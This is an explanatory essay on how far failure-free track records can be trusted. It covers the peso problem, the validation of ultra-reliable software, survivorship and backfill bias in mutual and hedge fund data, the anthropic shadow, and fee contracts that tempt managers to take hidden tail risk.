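Economists call this the peso problem. Mexico had long fixed its currency against the dollar, yet peso deposits paid more interest than dollar deposits. An investor could apparently convert dollars into pesos, collect the extra interest and convert them back at no risk. In 1976 Mexico let the peso float and it fell by 46%, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Peso problem*. The extra interest makes sense as payment for bearing the risk of such a fall. If the extra interest had been four percentage points, for example, a yearly chance of just under 9% of such a fall would have cancelled it, and it would take about 33 years without one to rule out a chance that high.

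The same bias affects research on share prices. A standard model explains asset returns by people's consumption, but when economists fit it to real data, it often implies that investors are implausibly averse to risk. *Peso Problems in the Estimation of the C-CAPM* finds that such estimates are not puzzling if investors expected a catastrophe that did not occur during the years studied.

The peso explanation is easy to abuse, because a sceptic can dismiss any good record by imagining a disaster large enough to outweigh it, and the record cannot rule that disaster out. The explanation is worth taking seriously only when there is independent reason to expect the disaster, such as a government running short of the dollars it needs to defend its currency.

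### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers met the same problem when they began using software to control aircraft. A common requirement for critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for thirty years would have roughly a one in ten chance of at least one such failure.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider an observer who has no prior knowledge of a program and sees it run for *t*₀ hours without failing. If failures arrive at a constant rate, the observer should put the chance of another *t* hours without failure at *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After a thousand failure-free hours, the chance of another thousand is one half. To have even odds of a billion failure-free hours, the observer would first have to watch the program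 run for a billion hours without failing, which is about 114,000 years.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), a NASA paper, calculates how long testers should expect to wait for the first failure of a system that has a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The wait is about 1.14 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. A single failure would still be too little to estimate the rate with any confidence.

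Fixing each fault as it appears improves the software but doesn't solve the problem. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. The faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. A repair can also introduce a new fault.

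Some complex software builds up an impressive record because many copies run for years. Switches in the US Bell telephone network reportedly met a requirement of no more than three minutes out of service a year, until a large outage on 15 January 1990. But that kind of evidence is available only after the public has started relying on the product.

Faster computers have since made it possible to simulate far more testing. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted this but found that, with enough simulated tests, the main worry becomes whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that checks the answers would detect a wrong one. They also denied ever having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can establish. The limit depends on the system and on what else is known about it.

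Another solution is to rely less on the software. Littlewood and Strigini reported in 1993 that British nuclear guidelines never allow a safety case to assume that critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Designers reach a stricter target by adding separate safety mechanisms. A pension fund can do something similar by giving no single manager more money than the fund could afford to lose.

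### Evidence from outside the record

A short record matters less to an investor who knows what would cause the loss. Anyone who knew that Lo's Capital Decimation Partners sold index puts could use the index's much longer history and calculate how much the fund would lose if the index fell steeply.

Engineers test a part under a heavier load than it will carry in use. Littlewood and Strigini warn that this works poorly for software, which often fails on a particular combination of inputs rather than under greater stress. Portfolios fall in between, because a fund may fail under a clear form of stress, such as a fall in the market, or because its lenders lose confidence in it on an otherwise ordinary day.

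Near misses help because they are more common than disasters. Suppose a fund comes close to ruin once every two years, and one in ten of these episodes ends in ruin. The yearly chance of ruin is then about 5%. A short record can show how often the close calls happen, but estimating the share that end in ruin requires knowing the fund's positions and lenders. Researchers working on self-driving cars take this approach because driving enough miles to measure the rate of rare catastrophes is impractical. *CUBICS* (2026) describes methods that combine tests, field data and near misses into a stated level of confidence.

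Outside knowledge can change the answer a great deal. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) considers a new contrast agent, a substance given to patients before a scan. None of the first 167 patients had a serious reaction, so the 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit of 1.8% on the risk, twelve times the known risk of the old agent. If doctors had expected the new agent to be about as risky as the old one, and had been 95% sure that it was no more than five times as risky, the limit would fall to 0.11%. Other starting beliefs with the same average risk give limits as high as 0.4%, so much of the answer comes from the doctors' judgement rather than the patient data.

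Winkler and colleagues also warn against choosing inputs just because they are cautious. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme that had given about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the cautious 3/*n* limit as the false-positive rate made the danger look smaller. It gave her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder, compared with 5.3% using all the available information.

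Conservative Bayesian inference applies caution to the conclusion instead. The assessor states only beliefs that the evidence can justify, such as 90% confidence that a system fails no more than once in a thousand demands. Many complete sets of beliefs fit that statement, and the method uses the one that, combined with the test results, gives the least favourable answer to the question being asked.

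This caution requires a much longer record without failure. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate how many demands a program must handle without failure to justify 99% confidence that it will handle the next 46. If the assessor starts by treating every failure probability as equally likely, the program must handle 4,602. If the assessor commits to only three broad facts about that starting belief and assumes the worst about the rest, it must handle 46,861.

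Evidence that the software may contain no faults is much more powerful. Suppose an assessor can justify a 50% belief that a program is perfect, and assumes the worst about everything else. By Salako and Muhammad's formula, after any number of failure-free demands there is at least an 83% chance that the program will handle the same number again without failing. Littlewood and Strigini's observer, who knew nothing, could give only 50%. But a single failure proves that the program is not perfect and reduces the guaranteed figure to zero.

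How much a failure-free record shows also depends on the tests being independent. Salako and Zhao considered an assessor who thinks there is a 5% chance that successes tend to come in runs. The assessor's worst-case confidence in the system rises with the first failure-free tests, peaks, and eventually falls towards zero. After a long enough run of successes, the more plausible explanation is that the tests were too easy or that failures went undetected.

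Investors can never justifiably believe that a hedge fund that sells options is free of tail risk. That belief is nearly justified for a fund that may not borrow, sell options or hold anything but short-term government debt, but investors would base it on the fund's rules and holdings, which they would know before the first monthly return.

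## Survivorship bias in track records

The calculations so far cover one fund from its first month. Trustees looking for a new manager usually begin with a list of funds that already have good records, which is not a fair sample of the funds that started. Survivorship bias is the error of judging a group by the members that remain to be measured.

Suppose 1,000 funds open on the same day, all run by managers with no skill, and each fund has a 10% chance of collapsing in any year. After five years about 590 funds have unbroken records, and after ten years about 349 do. If all the funds trade as Oz did, the survivors report returns of 15.5% a year before fees, but the average return including the funds that collapse is about 4.4%.

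The 349 ten-year records alone can't show how often such funds collapse, because they exclude every fund that did. But someone who also knows that 1,000 funds started can estimate the yearly collapse rate from the proportion that survived. If the collapses are independent, counting the collapsed funds after ten years gives a far better estimate than one fund's record over a century.

A list of funds can also look better than it should because of what researchers call backfilling, in which managers begin reporting after a good run and then add their earlier results. And anyone who looks at enough records will find an impressive one, even if no fund has closed and every history is complete.

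### The best of many

Lo calculated how well the best of a group of unskilled funds would appear to perform if each had a true Sharpe ratio of zero and their results varied independently. With 30 funds, the best fund's observed Sharpe ratio would be 2.04 on average and above 1.2 in 97.5% of cases.

Lo's figures fit a record of one year. Luck averages out over longer records, and the expected ratio falls with the square root of the number of years:

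| Funds with no skill | Best Sharpe ratio, 1 year | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 0.91 | 0.65 |

Real funds tend to rise and fall together, so the best record among 30 is less extreme than it would be if their returns were independent. A longer record gives trustees decent protection against managers who were merely lucky, but much less against those who sell options, whose Sharpe ratios can stay high until a disaster occurs.

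Sellers sometimes choose which track records buyers see. Companies that run mutual funds for the general public may start new funds quietly and advertise only some of them, much as an AI developer can choose which benchmark scores to publish. Jorion and Schwarz (2017), in *The Fix is In*, cite an estimate that 23% of American mutual funds investing in domestic shares began this way. Before they opened to the public, these funds beat other funds by 9.8 percentage points a year, or by 1.4 to 3.5 points after adjustment for risk.

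### Mutual funds that close

American mutual funds have to report their returns, so researchers can trace many that no longer exist. *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance* (Elton, Gruber and Blake, 1995) tracked the funds that existed at the end of 1976, using the terms of each merger to work out what investors in the absorbed fund had received. Of 188 larger share funds, 42 had been absorbed by the end of 1993. After adjustment for risk, the surviving funds trailed the market by 0.13% a year, while the absorbed funds trailed it by 2.88%. Leaving out the absorbed funds raised the average by between 0.4 and 1 percentage point a year, depending on the length of the period studied.

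Longer track records of surviving funds are more biased than short ones, even though they look more reassuring. Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues, in *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, analysed 2,071 American share funds from 1962 to 1995 and found that the bias grew from 0.07 percentage points a year in one-year samples to about 1 percentage point a year in samples longer than 15 years. Length matters because funds rarely close after a single bad year. If investors and fund companies judge a fund on its last few years together, last year's return has influenced only one round of closures, while a return from ten years ago has influenced several.

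*Why Worry About Survivorship Bias?*, a newer paper from the fund company Dimensional, covers American share funds from 1991 to 2020. The median surviving fund trailed its risk-adjusted benchmark by 0.84% a year, while the median of all funds trailed by 1.44%. The gap of 0.60 percentage points a year is close to the older estimates and large compared with the differences in skill that trustees are trying to detect.

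A database may have survivorship bias even when its publisher has tried to remove it. The University of Chicago sold a mutual fund database with "Survivor Bias Free" in its title. In *A First Look at the Accuracy of the CRSP Mutual Fund Database*, Elton, Gruber and Blake (2001) looked up 154 small share funds from 1976 and found that the database had no monthly returns for 51 of them. All but one of the 51 had merged or closed. Researchers who used the monthly data overstated average performance by about 0.36 percentage points a year.

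Brown, Goetzmann and colleagues (1992) showed in *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies* that fund closures can also make managers' performance look predictable when it is not. Suppose some funds take much more risk than others, and the worst performers close each year. A risky fund that is still open after two years has probably done well in both, so the first year's winners seem to win again in the second.

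In practice, survivorship bias seems to make performance look less persistent rather than more. Carhart and colleagues found this when they compared surviving mutual funds with all mutual funds. Funds closing after several bad years would explain it, because a fund with a terrible first year stays in the sample only if it recovers. The direction of the bias depends on the rule for closing funds, which investors seldom know.

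### Hedge funds and their added histories

Hedge funds report their returns to commercial databases voluntarily, mainly to attract investors, and can stop at any time. Malkiel and Saha (2004), in *Hedge Funds*, obtained the records of both live and dead funds from TASS, one of the largest databases. Of 604 funds reporting in 1996, only 124 were still reporting in 2004. From 1996 to 2003, the survivors returned an average of 13.50% a year, while all funds together returned 9.71%. The gap of nearly 3.8 percentage points was about three times the one Malkiel and Saha found for mutual funds in the same years.

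*Hedge Funds*, a survey by Getmansky, Lee and Lo (2015), reports earlier estimates of the bias for hedge funds ranging from 0.16 to 3 points. Estimates differ partly because comparing survivors with dead funds gives a larger number than comparing survivors with all funds. The published version of Malkiel and Saha's article put the gap between live and dead funds at 8.4 points. Databases also differ in how well they keep records of dead funds. Malkiel and Saha cite a comparison in which the bias was over 1.6 points lower with data from a rival of TASS that collected less about dissolved funds.

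TASS merged with another database, and Aggarwal and Jorion (2010) concluded in *Hidden Survivorship in Hedge Fund Returns* that 60% of the funds TASS added between April 1999 and November 2001 had probably come from a list of funds still alive in March 1999. The resulting bias averaged more than 5% a year.

Backfilling can matter as much as fund closure. Jorion and Schwarz found that about 40% of the returns in two large databases were backfilled. Before funds were listed, their average monthly return was 0.77 percentage points higher than their exposure to common risks would explain, compared with 0.05 points lower afterwards.

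The usual remedy for backfill bias was to delete the first one or two years of every fund's returns. This worked poorly because the median fund had 16 months of backfill, but about one in ten had more than six years. In TASS, the average return was 10.16% a year with no correction, 8.82% after deleting the first two years, and 5.66% when Jorion and Schwarz deleted all returns from before the date each fund was added to the database.

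Backfilling also keeps changing a database's record of past years. In the 2006 edition of TASS, 6% of the returns for 2005 were backfilled. In the edition Jorion and Schwarz used, a decade later, the share was 41%, because funds that had joined in the meantime had added their 2005 results.

Survivorship and backfill bias interact. For 1996 to 2014, Getmansky and colleagues calculated an average return of 12.6% from the raw data. Adding the closed funds alone lowered it to 9.7%, and removing backfill alone lowered it to 11.5%. Doing both lowered it to 6.3%, a much larger drop than the two separate drops combined. This is probably because closed funds had backfilled too, so adding them without correcting their histories brings in many more high backfilled returns.

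### Returns nobody reported

Even a database that keeps defunct funds may lack the returns from their last months. Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that nearly failed in 1998, lost 92% of its capital in the year to October 1998, and Malkiel and Saha note that it reported none of those losses to the databases. They cite a calculation that if every fund that left the databases had lost half its value in the following month, the industry's average return would fall by more than six percentage points a year.

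That assumption is probably far too harsh for most funds. Some managers stop reporting because they have all the money they can use. Getmansky and colleagues cite an estimate that 8.7% of hedge funds left the databases each year between 1995 and 2004 but only 3.1% failed. *Recovering Delisting Returns of Hedge Funds* (Hodder, Jackwerth and Kolokolova, 2014) estimated the missing returns from the portfolios of funds that invest in other hedge funds. On average they were close to the returns of live funds, but they were significantly negative for funds that had been doing badly and left without giving a clear reason.

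*Inferring Reporting-Related Biases in Hedge Fund Databases from Hedge Fund Equity Holdings* (Agarwal, Fos and Jiang, 2009) uses the share holdings that large investment firms must disclose to American regulators. It finds that firms started reporting to databases after unusually good returns, which then faded, and that their returns got worse after they stopped reporting.

Researchers disagree about whether hedge funds that never report to public databases perform worse than those that do. *Out of the Dark* (Aiken, Clifford and Ellis, 2013) used returns from regulatory filings by hedge fund investors. According to CFA Institute's (2013) summary, funds in the databases beat their risk-adjusted benchmarks by 0.72 to 1.20 percentage points a quarter, while funds outside them did so by an insignificant 0.05. *The Hedge Fund Industry is Bigger (and has Performed Better) Than You Think* (Barth,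 Joenvaara and colleagues, 2020) found the opposite in newer data that large funds must file with the government. From 2013 to 2016, funds outside the public databases returned 29% in total, compared with 10% for those inside them.

Both may be correct, but for different funds. The newer study covers only funds above a certain size and weights larger funds more heavily, and a very large, successful fund has little reason to advertise. Investors without access to such data cannot tell whether a fund missing from the databases has failed or is too successful to need them.

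### Hidden tail risk among the survivors

Selection favours funds exposed to a rare disaster until that disaster happens. Suppose 900 funds hold ordinary portfolios and 100 sell puts on a share index. Each ordinary fund has a 10% chance every year of doing badly enough to close. The put sellers do well every year until a market crash ruins them all. After ten years without a crash, about 314 ordinary funds and all 100 put sellers remain. The put sellers' share of the funds has risen from 10% to 24%, although no manager has changed strategy. An investor who then picks the funds with the smoothest returns will hold mostly put sellers.

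Real hedge funds show some of this pattern. Getmansky and colleagues report that funds still in business had smoother returns than funds that had closed. Either investors' preference for high Sharpe ratios or better risk control would explain this, so smooth returns alone don't show how much tail risk the surviving funds carry. Their survey also cites evidence that standard deviation poorly predicts which funds will disappear, and that measures of large losses predict this better.

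In the same survey, correcting for closure and backfill raised the standard deviation of the average hedge fund return only from 5.9% to 6.3%, but it raised the largest peak-to-trough loss from 14.9% to 20.5%. Trustees who used the raw data would have estimated the standard deviation about right but underestimated the largest loss by more than a quarter.

After a crash, the bias reverses. A list made then would leave out the hundred put sellers, and anyone studying it would conclude that few managers had ever sold puts. In 2008, 21% of the funds in TASS stopped reporting, compared with 6% to 10% a year from 1996 to 2006.

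### National markets

Investors who study historical share prices often rely on data from the United States, where the market has operated with few interruptions for two centuries. But Russian shareholders lost everything after the revolution of 1917, as did Chinese shareholders after 1949. Brown, Goetzmann and Ross (1995), in *Survival*, showed that looking only at assets that survived creates a false link between risk and return. A volatile market could easily have failed, so one that survived usually had good luck. The riskiest survivors therefore show the highest returns even if risk was never rewarded.

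Jorion and Goetzmann (1999), in *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century*, collected share price indices for 39 countries. From 1921 to 1996, American prices rose by 4.3% a year after inflation, the most of any country, while the median elsewhere was 0.8%. An investor in 1921 could not have known which country would come first. On this view, the American figure is a track record singled out afterwards as the best of many.

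Later work found a smaller gap. Jorion and Goetzmann's main comparison left out dividends, which were a large part of what shareholders earned. *The Worldwide Equity Premium* (Dimson, Marsh and Staunton, 2006) included them for 17 countries from 1900 to 2005 and found that shares worldwide had beaten short-term American government debt by 4.7% a year, compared with about 5.5% for American shares alone. *Survival Bias and the Equity Premium Puzzle* (Li and Xu, 2002) argued that survival could explain a large part of the American return only if markets were very unlikely to survive, which does not fit the historical record.

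*Stocks for the Long Run?* (Anarkulova, Cederburg and O'Doherty, 2022) used data from 39 developed countries, going back as far as 1841, to estimate a 12% chance that a diversified investor would lose money after inflation over thirty years. So survival seems to have biased estimates of the average return only modestly, but made long periods of losses much easier to overlook.

### Learning from successful firms

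Managers who want to improve a company often study successful ones. Jerker Denrell, who studies how organisations learn, argued in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003) that this makes risky practices look better than they are. Suppose 100 firms adopt a bold strategy that bankrupts half of them and earns the other half a 20% return, while 100 cautious firms all earn 8%. A consultant who visits the firms still in business will find that the bold ones earn more than twice as much, and may well recommend their strategy even though it loses money on average.

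Adding failed firms to the sample would correct survivorship bias, but it would not make the top performers good examples to follow. In *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, Denrell and Liu (2012) simulated a game of many rounds. Success in one round made success in the next more likely, and the strength of this effect varied between players. Players who won almost every round were less able on average than those who won somewhat fewer, because a nearly perfect score usually meant that early luck had made later wins more likely.

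Differences in risk can have the same effect. Suppose 500 careful managers have yearly returns that average 8% with a standard deviation of 5%, and 500 reckless managers have returns that average 2% with a standard deviation of 20%. If returns follow a bell curve, about 223 careful managers and 70 reckless ones will earn between 8% and 16%. About 68 reckless managers will earn more than 24%, but probably no careful ones will. If both groups' returns varied equally, a higher return would always be better evidence of skill.

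Investors can avoid many gamblers whose results swing widely by passing over the very top of the rankings and hiring from the next tier. This could easily fail against hidden tail risk, because a manager who sells options and reports a steady 3% above the benchmark will often be in that next tier.

### Disasters that leave no observers

In all these cases someone can, at least in principle, count those that did not survive. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, considered disasters that would have left nobody to do the counting, such as a large enough asteroid impact or volcanic eruption. Suppose such a disaster had a 50% chance of happening in the past, and intelligent life had only a 10% chance of arising or surviving if it did, but was certain to exist otherwise. Only about 9% of the worlds that now contain observers would have the disaster in their history (0.05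 out of 0.55). On this argument, observers who estimated the risk from their own past would put it too low. The Moon's craters offer a partial check for asteroids, because impacts there leave a record without harming anyone on Earth.

Teruji Thomas's *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) denies that unobservable catastrophes bias the historical record in the way that closed funds bias a database. Thomas argues that a safe world is more likely than a dangerous one to contain anyone today, so our being alive is evidence of low risk and has to be counted with the other evidence. Christopher King's *Anthropically Blind* (2023) argues that correcting risk estimates for survivorship is inconsistent, because someone who chose a rule for estimating risk before knowing whether they would survive would not choose to make that correction.

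Trustees who choose a fund in advance and watch it survive for ten years can treat its survival as evidence about how often such funds fail. If they instead find the fund on a list of survivors, they learn nothing about that rate from its survival. The dispute over the anthropic shadow is largely about which of these positions humanity is in.

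## Pay for results and the attempts to repair it

The usual fee makes a hidden tail position profitable for a fund manager. Oz, the invented manager with no skill, could put his investors' $100 million into Treasury bills. He would match the benchmark, earn no performance fee and collect 2% a year, or about $10.4 million over five years if nobody left. Investors probably would leave, though, because he would be taking half of a 4% return. If he sells binary calls instead, his expected fees are more than $19 million, even allowing for the chance of a crash. They would be about $29 million if each good year also brought in new money worth a fifth of the fund.

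Oz gains from the calls because he shares in the profits but not in the losses. In the first year, the calls have a 90% chance of putting the fund $11.5 million ahead of the benchmark and a 10% chance of putting it $99.5 million behind. He takes a fifth of the gain, $2.3 million, and pays nothing towards the shortfall. If he also had to pay a fifth of the shortfall, he would owe $19.9 million after a crash, and his expected performance fee would fall from about $2.1 million to $80,000. Economists call his actual fee convex because, on a graph, it is flat until the fund's return reaches the benchmark and then rises. A manager paid this way gains from a wider spread of results even if the average stays the same.

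Few managers could pay $19.9 million, and investors cannot collect more than the manager has, a problem known as limited liability. Many hedge funds use a milder remedy called a high-water mark, which allows a performance fee only on gains above the fund's previous peak. After a crash, Oz's fund would need about 29 good years in a row to get back to $100 million. But Foster and Young point out that instead of waiting, he can close the fund and start another under a new name the next year.

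Makarov and Plantin (2015), in *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling*, modelled managers who can secretly make trades with no expected profit in order to look skilled. They found that a high-water mark gives these managers no reason to gamble if the fund's size does not depend on its results, but generally fails if good results attract new money. The temptation to gamble is greatest for impatient managers, and in strategies where skill shows up clearly in returns and works as well with a large fund as with a small one. In a simplified version of the model where managers can choose any pattern of gains and losses, their best choice is to sell insurance against disaster and add random noise to the premiums so that investors cannot recognise the trade.

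In *Fake Alphas, Tail Risk and Reputation Traps*, Di Maggio (2015) found that managers may sell such insurance even when they expect investors to reward anyone who comes through a crash well. Protection costs money in every calm year, so a manager who buys it looks worse than competitors until a crash comes. The two models differ on who is most likely to gamble. In Di Maggio's, managers exploit excellent reputations, while Makarov and Plantin point to "fallen stars", who showed early promise and then disappointed. Trustees therefore have little reason to trust a manager just because the record is very good, or to suspect only those whose records have slipped.

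### Three remedies and a proof

Foster and Young distinguish two problems that pay might solve. The alignment problem is to get a fund's manager to act in the investors' interest. The separation problem is to find terms that skilled managers will accept and unskilled ones will refuse. A contract that stopped Oz from selling calls would solve the first problem but not the second, because the trustees would still be paying him 2% a year to hold Treasury bills.

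One remedy is to pay the manager only at the end. Suppose a $100 million fund runs for ten years, the benchmark doubles, and the manager then receives 20% of the fund's gains above the benchmark. A mimic who fakes returns 3% a year above the benchmark has a 74% chance of collecting $13.8 million and otherwise gets nothing, for an average of $10.2 million. If he fakes 10% a year, his chance of being paid falls to 39%, but the payment rises to $63.7 million and the average to $24.6 million. Deferring pay removes the fees he would have collected before a crash, but he still gains on average by gambling for the final fee.

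Another attempted repair is to make managers invest their own money in the fund. Foster and Young note that a manager can offset this stake by taking opposite positions elsewhere. Even if the contract forbids that, the stake is a weak deterrent, because fair bets leave the expected value of the mimic's own money unchanged and he still has a chance of earning a fee on everyone else's. A skilled manager who earns 3% a year for ten years ends up with a larger stake and the full fee. The mimic's expected wealth is 74% of that total, the same as the ratio of their expected fees when neither has a stake.

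A manager who dislikes risk would fake less if he had a large stake in the fund, but Foster and Young doubt that he would stop. A stake also can't deter a manager who believes the fund is safe, and the partners of Long-Term Capital Management had much of their own wealth in their fund.

The most promising remedy in theory is a penalty for bad results. To make sure the manager can pay it, the contract requires a deposit, which a third party holds in escrow until the fund closes. Let *d* be the deposit and *F* the total fee for reaching *X* times the benchmark. All sums are measured relative to what the benchmark would have earned.

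A skilled manager could instead have invested the deposit privately and turned it into *Xd*. Running the fund gives the manager *d* + *F*, so the job is worth taking only if *d* + *F* is greater than *Xd*, that is, if *F* is greater than (*X* − 1)*d*.

A mimic who takes the job has a 1/*X* chance of finishing with *d* + *F* and otherwise loses the deposit, so on average he finishes with (*d* + *F*)/*X*. If he stays away, he keeps *d*. The job is worth taking if (*d* + *F*)/*X* is greater than *d*, which means *F* must be greater than (*X* − 1)*d*.

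Skilled managers and mimics who are indifferent to risk find the contract worthwhile under the same condition, so any combination of fee and penalty that keeps out these mimics also keeps out the skilled. With a deposit of $20 million and a target of 3% a year for ten years, the fee must be more than $6.9 million for either to take part. A larger deposit increases the mimic's loss from failure, but it also ties up more money that the skilled manager could have invested at a profit.

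The proof depends on two assumptions that real managers may not meet. The first is that the mimic is indifferent to risk. Most people are not, and a mimic who had to deposit a life's savings might well stay away. The skilled manager in the model never fails, and so does not risk losing the deposit, but real skilled managers sometimes do fail, and a large deposit would deter some of them too. The second assumption is that the skilled manager could earn the same return by investing the deposit alone. If the skill requires a research staff and a large fund, the manager gives up much less by leaving the deposit in escrow, and a penalty could then deter mimics without deterring skilled managers.

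### Contracts that work under other assumptions

Makarov and Plantin propose a contract that eliminates the incentive to gamble. It postpones the manager's pay and moves the payment dates as the manager's record develops. The promised amount also changes, so that it is always worth at least what the manager could get elsewhere. The contract works because a gamble can change investors' opinion of the manager only temporarily, and in the long run investors learn the manager's true skill from the record.

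That assumption is also why Foster and Young's result, which applies to a fund with a fixed term, does not apply to the contract. Nearly every mimic crashes over a long enough period, but that period may be very long, like the 74 years an investor needed in the earlier example of 3% excess returns. Makarov and Plantin predict the most gambling where skill has a large effect on returns, which is also where investors would learn the truth soonest. The contract should therefore be more practical for managers who promise large excess returns than for those who promise a steady 3%.

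In *Risking Other People's Money*, DeMarzo, Livdan and Tchistyi set aside skill and ask what it costs to stop a manager from gambling. In the simplest version of their model, a project either succeeds or earns nothing. The manager can slack off, and can also secretly raise the chance of success by accepting a small chance of disaster.

Suppose a project has a 50% chance of success, which would bring in $10 million, and the manager will work only if promised a $1 million bonus for success. Gambling raises the chance of success by four percentage points, which adds $40,000 to the manager's expected bonus, but it also adds a 1% chance of losing $100 million. To deter the gamble, the investors must make the manager's expected loss from a disaster at least $40,000. Since the chance of disaster is 1%, at least $4 million of pay must be at stake. The investors have to promise that sum even if the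 project earns nothing, and withhold it only after a disaster. With $4 million at stake, the manager receives an average of $4.5 million from a project that earns an average of $5 million.

If the chance of disaster were 5%, only $800,000 would need to be at stake. The rarer the disaster, the more money must be at stake to deter it, because a penalty that is less likely to be imposed has to be larger.

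In the 1% case, the investors do better by letting the manager gamble. They keep $500,000 on average if they prevent the gamble, and about $3.9 million on average if they allow it and pay only the success bonus, even though the gamble wastes an average of $600,000 of value. A principal can thus understand the risk completely and still choose a contract that rewards it. The investors bear the $100 million loss in this example. If lenders or the public bore part of it, the investors would have even less reason to prevent the gamble.

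Investors can do much better if they can see when a disaster has struck, whether or not their own firm was exposed to it. DeMarzo and colleagues give the example of a building that survives an earthquake, which is evidence that its builder did not cut corners. Similarly, a bank that survives a financial crisis while others fail probably did not gamble. Investors can promise a manager a $4 million bonus if the firm survives a disaster. This deters gambling as well as the guaranteed $4 million did, but investors pay it only 1% of the time, so it costs $40,000 on average. The method would not work for oil spills, because a year without a spill may mean only that a careless company was lucky.

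Investors could pay the bonus by giving managers put options on companies that a crisis would probably ruin, and letting them cash in the options only if their own firm is still healthy. DeMarzo and colleagues warn that this would also give managers a reason to bring competitors down. Investors also have to name the right disaster in advance, because a manager promised a bonus for surviving a crash in share prices could still sell insurance against a collapse in house prices.

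The bonus avoids Foster and Young's result because pay no longer depends only on the fund's returns. The investors also need to know roughly how likely the disaster is and how much gambling would raise the manager's bonus. Even then, the bonus only partly solves the problem, because a multi-year contract has to cut a manager's future pay after poor results to keep the manager working hard. A manager who has done badly enough has little left to lose, and *Risking Other People's Money* finds that such managers gamble even under the best possible contract.

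Neglect can also expose a business to tail risk. In *Large Risks, Limited Liability and Dynamic Moral Hazard*, Biais, Mariotti and colleagues cite the March 2005 explosion at BP's Texas refinery, which an independent panel linked to poor safety leadership. In their model, a manager runs a steadily profitable business and can make large accidents less likely through prevention work that the principal cannot see. Under the best contract, the manager starts without pay. If enough time passes without an accident, the business may grow, and after a further accident-free period the manager starts to receive a wage. An accident stops the wage, and repeated accidents shrink the business.

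After several accidents, the manager has no pay left to lose, so the principal shrinks the business to reduce how much the manager can gain by neglecting safety. Investors who add money to a fund after several good years do something similar to the growth part of this contract. But Oz collects his fees every year, so he has already been paid for those good years when the new money arrives. In the model, the business grows before the manager is paid, and the manager loses much of the promised pay if an accident follows.

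Biais and colleagues assume that the manager has skills the project needs, so there are no mimics to screen out. They also assume that both sides keep to the contract for as long as it runs, so the manager cannot close the business after an accident and open another, as Oz can. And the contract can penalize the manager only after an accident has happened. If the feared accident happens once a century and destroys the business, stopping the manager's wage comes too late for anyone to learn from it, though the threat may still have encouraged some care beforehand.

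### Bank executives before 2008

The 2008 financial crisis let researchers test whether pay had mattered in practice. Many critics blamed bonuses and share options for rewarding short-term profits. If they were right, banks whose chief executives held large stakes should have done better, because those executives had the most to lose.

Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, found the opposite in a sample of 95 large American banks and other lenders. They measured each chief executive's stake at the end of 2006 by how much money he would gain if the bank's shares rose by 1%. A stake one standard deviation larger was associated with share returns 9.6 percentage points lower during the crisis. Neither large cash bonuses nor option holdings that rewarded volatility were associated with worse returns.

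The chief executives also behaved as if they had not expected the crash. At the end of 2006, the median chief executive held shares and options worth more than eight times his pay for the year. More than three-quarters sold no shares on the market over the next two years, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no reported trades that would have protected them against a fall. The average loss on shares was $31.5 million and the median $5.1 million. Fahlenbrach and Stulz concluded that these executives had taken risks they believed were good for shareholders.

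Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, objected that losses measured from the peak leave out the money executives had already taken out. They looked at the top five executives at each of two investment banks that collapsed in 2008, Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers:

| 2000 to 2008, in 2009 dollars | Bear Stearns | Lehman Brothers |
|---|---|---|
| Holdings at the start of 2000 | about $800 million | about $600 million |
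| Cash bonuses | over $300 million | over $150 million |
| Sales of shares and options | about $1.1 billion | about $850 million |
| Total cash taken out | about $1.4 billion | about $1 billion |

Bear Stearns's chief executive until January 2008 had shares worth $963 million at their peak and received $61 million for them when JPMorgan bought the bank. Even so, the five executives as a group took out far more than their holdings had been worth in 2000. Shareholders who kept their shares from 2000 to 2008 lost most of their money, and the banks clawed back none of the bonuses.

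Both sets of figures can be right, since one counts from the end of 2006 and the other from 2000. Neither shows what caused the risks. Bebchuk and colleagues studied two banks chosen because they failed, and executives at healthy banks also collected bonuses and sold shares in those years. Bebchuk and colleagues show that executives at the two failed banks could profit from risks that later ruined their firms, but acknowledge that these executives may not have seen the danger. Fahlenbrach and Stulz compared banks, but examined only the top five executives at each. According to Makarov and Plantin, the Swiss bank UBS told its shareholders in 2008 that its pay system had failed to distinguish skill from profits that came from cheap funding.

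A large shareholding is also a flawed safeguard, because a bank's shareholders have limited liability too. If the bank loses more than its shares are worth, its lenders or the government bear the rest. Giving the chief executive more shares aligns his interests with those of shareholders, which may encourage him to take risks that benefit them and endanger everyone else. Fahlenbrach and Stulz acknowledge research that points in this direction. It would explain why the banks whose chief executives held the largest stakes did worst, but so would bad luck, and one crisis is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

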